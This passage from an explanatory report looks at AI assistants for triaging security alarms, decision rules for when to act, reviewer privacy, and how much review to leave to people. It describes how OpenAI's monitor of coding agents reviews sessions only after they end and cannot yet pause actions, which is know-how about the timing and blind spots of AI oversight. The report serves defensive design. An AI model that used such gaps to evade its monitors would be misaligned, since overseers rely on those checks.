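A second trial found gains in both speed and accuracy, but the size of the accuracy gain is unclear. Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate two simulated alarms with or without a tool made by Dropzone AI. Those with the tool finished 45% and 61% faster. The association's announcement reports accuracy gains of 22% and 29%, but Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracies of 97% with the tool against 86% without it on one alarm, and 85% against 81% on the other, which are gains of only 13% and 5%. Dropzone supported the project, although the association says the company had no influence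 on the research. Neither account reports what happened when the tool was wrong, and Microsoft tested its own product in the first trial, so both trials call for some caution.

Banstola and colleagues studied real alarms, but without a control group. Two of the researchers worked as analysts at the university's centre for 14 months and built an assistant that collected evidence and drafted a report. Six other analysts then used it on 108 alarms they chose themselves. The researchers relied partly on the three main users' memories to estimate that the assistant saved them 30% to 50% of their time.

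The analysts reused at least part of the draft for 91% of the alarms but agreed with its verdict for only 67%. The assistant rated 40 alarms uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from one type of internet tunnel, which makes a computer reachable from outside. Such a tunnel looks suspicious in a company but is ordinary at a university, where students run their own devices.

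Reviewers add this knowledge, but it could also help an intruder who used the same type of tunnel, because analysts are in the habit of closing such alarms. On 26 of the alarms, analysts also deleted the assistant's doubts before filing the report. If builders later train a classifier on the filed verdicts, they will treat quick judgements as certain labels.

The assistant once invented a suspicious web address that appeared in none of its sources, and an analyst found out only by asking where it came from. Analysts hardly used the tool until the researchers added screenshots of the original evidence. Its share of the centre's alarms then rose from almost nothing to about 48% in the last four weeks. Screenshots let analysts check a claim without repeating the work, which should also reduce automation bias, though the study didn't measure that. The participants were experienced and used an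 experimental tool at their own risk, so a newcomer using an officially approved tool may well be less careful.

### When to act on an alarm

An alarm that is 15% likely to be real justifies a look but rarely justifies closing an account. The operator can wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* compares several policies for deciding when to act. Under an m-strike policy, the operator acts after a fixed number of alarms. Under a Bayes policy, the operator updates the probability of an intrusion with each signal and acts when it is high enough. Under the policy the paper proposes, the operator calculates how long to wait after a signal before acting. The exact solution is hard to use, but a simpler version that looks only a short way ahead outperformed both other policies in simulations.

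As with the signals at Hugging Face, a second alarm is much stronger evidence if it is independent of the first. It then multiplies the odds of a threat by 1,800, the ratio of recall to false-positive rate, and makes a threat almost certain. But a chemistry student who set off one false alarm may have a 50% chance of setting off another with the next question. If false alarms repeat that often, the second alarm multiplies the odds by only 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and the probability of a threat rises to about 24%. A policy that counts strikes would treat both cases the same.

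Waiting also lets a real threat continue. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, h the harm a real threat does per hour, t the number of hours the operator would wait and c the cost of acting against an innocent user. If waiting would settle the matter, acting now is better when

p × h × t > (1 − p) × c

For an alarm that is 15% likely to be real, this means acting at once if a real attack would do more than about 5.6 times as much harm during the wait as acting on a false alarm would. A spam account that posts a few more advertisements overnight falls well below that threshold. A thief who can copy the customer database in ten minutes may be above it, because the thief would have all the data before a second alarm or a reviewer arrived. Waiting also doesn't help against a user who needs only one harmful answer.

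An operator can make c smaller by choosing an action that is easy to undo. Pausing one file transfer for ten minutes does little harm to an innocent employee, so an automatic system can do it on weak evidence while a reviewer decides what to do about the account. OpenAI's monitor of coding agents can't pause actions this way yet, because it reads sessions after they end. Tarre reports that the company hopes to shorten the delay until the monitor can check actions before an agent takes them.

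### Privacy, distressing material and innocent members of a group

Every false alarm that a reviewer opens exposes an innocent person's activity, and the running example produces about 500 false alarms a day even at a false-positive rate of 0.05%. According to Tarre, OpenAI argues that its monitor limits this exposure by showing people only the sessions that look problematic. Anthropic's authorised staff read flagged conversations in a secure environment.

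Review can also be hard on the reviewers. Tamkin and colleagues mention repetitive work and potentially distressing material among the reasons for having a model, rather than people, analyse conversations. Written summaries can spare reviewers some of this, but they will usually need to see the original conversation to confirm a serious case.

Anthropic didn't let Clio, which groups similar conversations, act on accounts by itself. Tamkin and colleagues explain that automatically banning everyone in a suspicious group would also ban some users who had done nothing wrong. About 3% of conversations didn't clearly belong in their group, which would be about 30 people in a group of 1,000 accounts with one conversation each. Even a perfect group shows only that requests are similar. Fifty accounts that ask for the same unusual essay could be a spam network or a school class with one assignment,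 and a reviewer can check when the accounts were created and what else they did to help tell which. Tamkin and colleagues write that automatic action would require more rigorous analysis and human oversight to be accurate and fair.

### How much to leave to people

The first argument for less human review is the volume of alerts. Yang, Chen and colleagues collected 115 million network alerts from one security centre over four years, or about 79,000 a day, for *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024). Spending ten minutes on each alert would take more than 1,600 reviewers, so no such centre can have people check every alert.

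AI systems also now judge many alarms well. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports an agent that recognised 97.1% of real threats and rejected 73.4% of false alarms. It puts experienced analysts at 85% to 90% and 70% to 80%, but those ranges come from operational data, not from analysts judging the same cases. At the agent's rates, the 590 alarms on the million-conversation service would fall to about 220, and reviewing them would take five people instead of 13. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 was right about 97% to 98% of alarms from two public datasets. However, one dataset contained only five real threats, of which GPT-5 found four, and public datasets are a poor test of threats that nobody has described.

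The argument is convincing for familiar alarms, especially where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, but it is weaker for unfamiliar ones. The university's analysts corrected their assistant with facts about students that weren't in any log. Someone also has to be answerable when a user loses an account or a company shuts down a server, and that person needs to understand the case well enough to explain the decision. Moosmann's results suggest that many reviewers don't currently understand cases that well, so having a person sign off on an AI verdict doesn't by itself provide accountability.

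A reviewer adds most when their judgement is independent of the monitor's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on AI advice when they must decide before seeing it, although this gives up some of the time the assistant saves. It is still practical for a sample. Reviewing 30 of each day's alarms and 30 conversations that the assistant cleared, all without seeing its verdict, takes about ten hours a day at ten minutes each. The cleared conversations should be sampled from those the monitor had initially flagged, because real threats are far more common among them than in the rest of the traffic.
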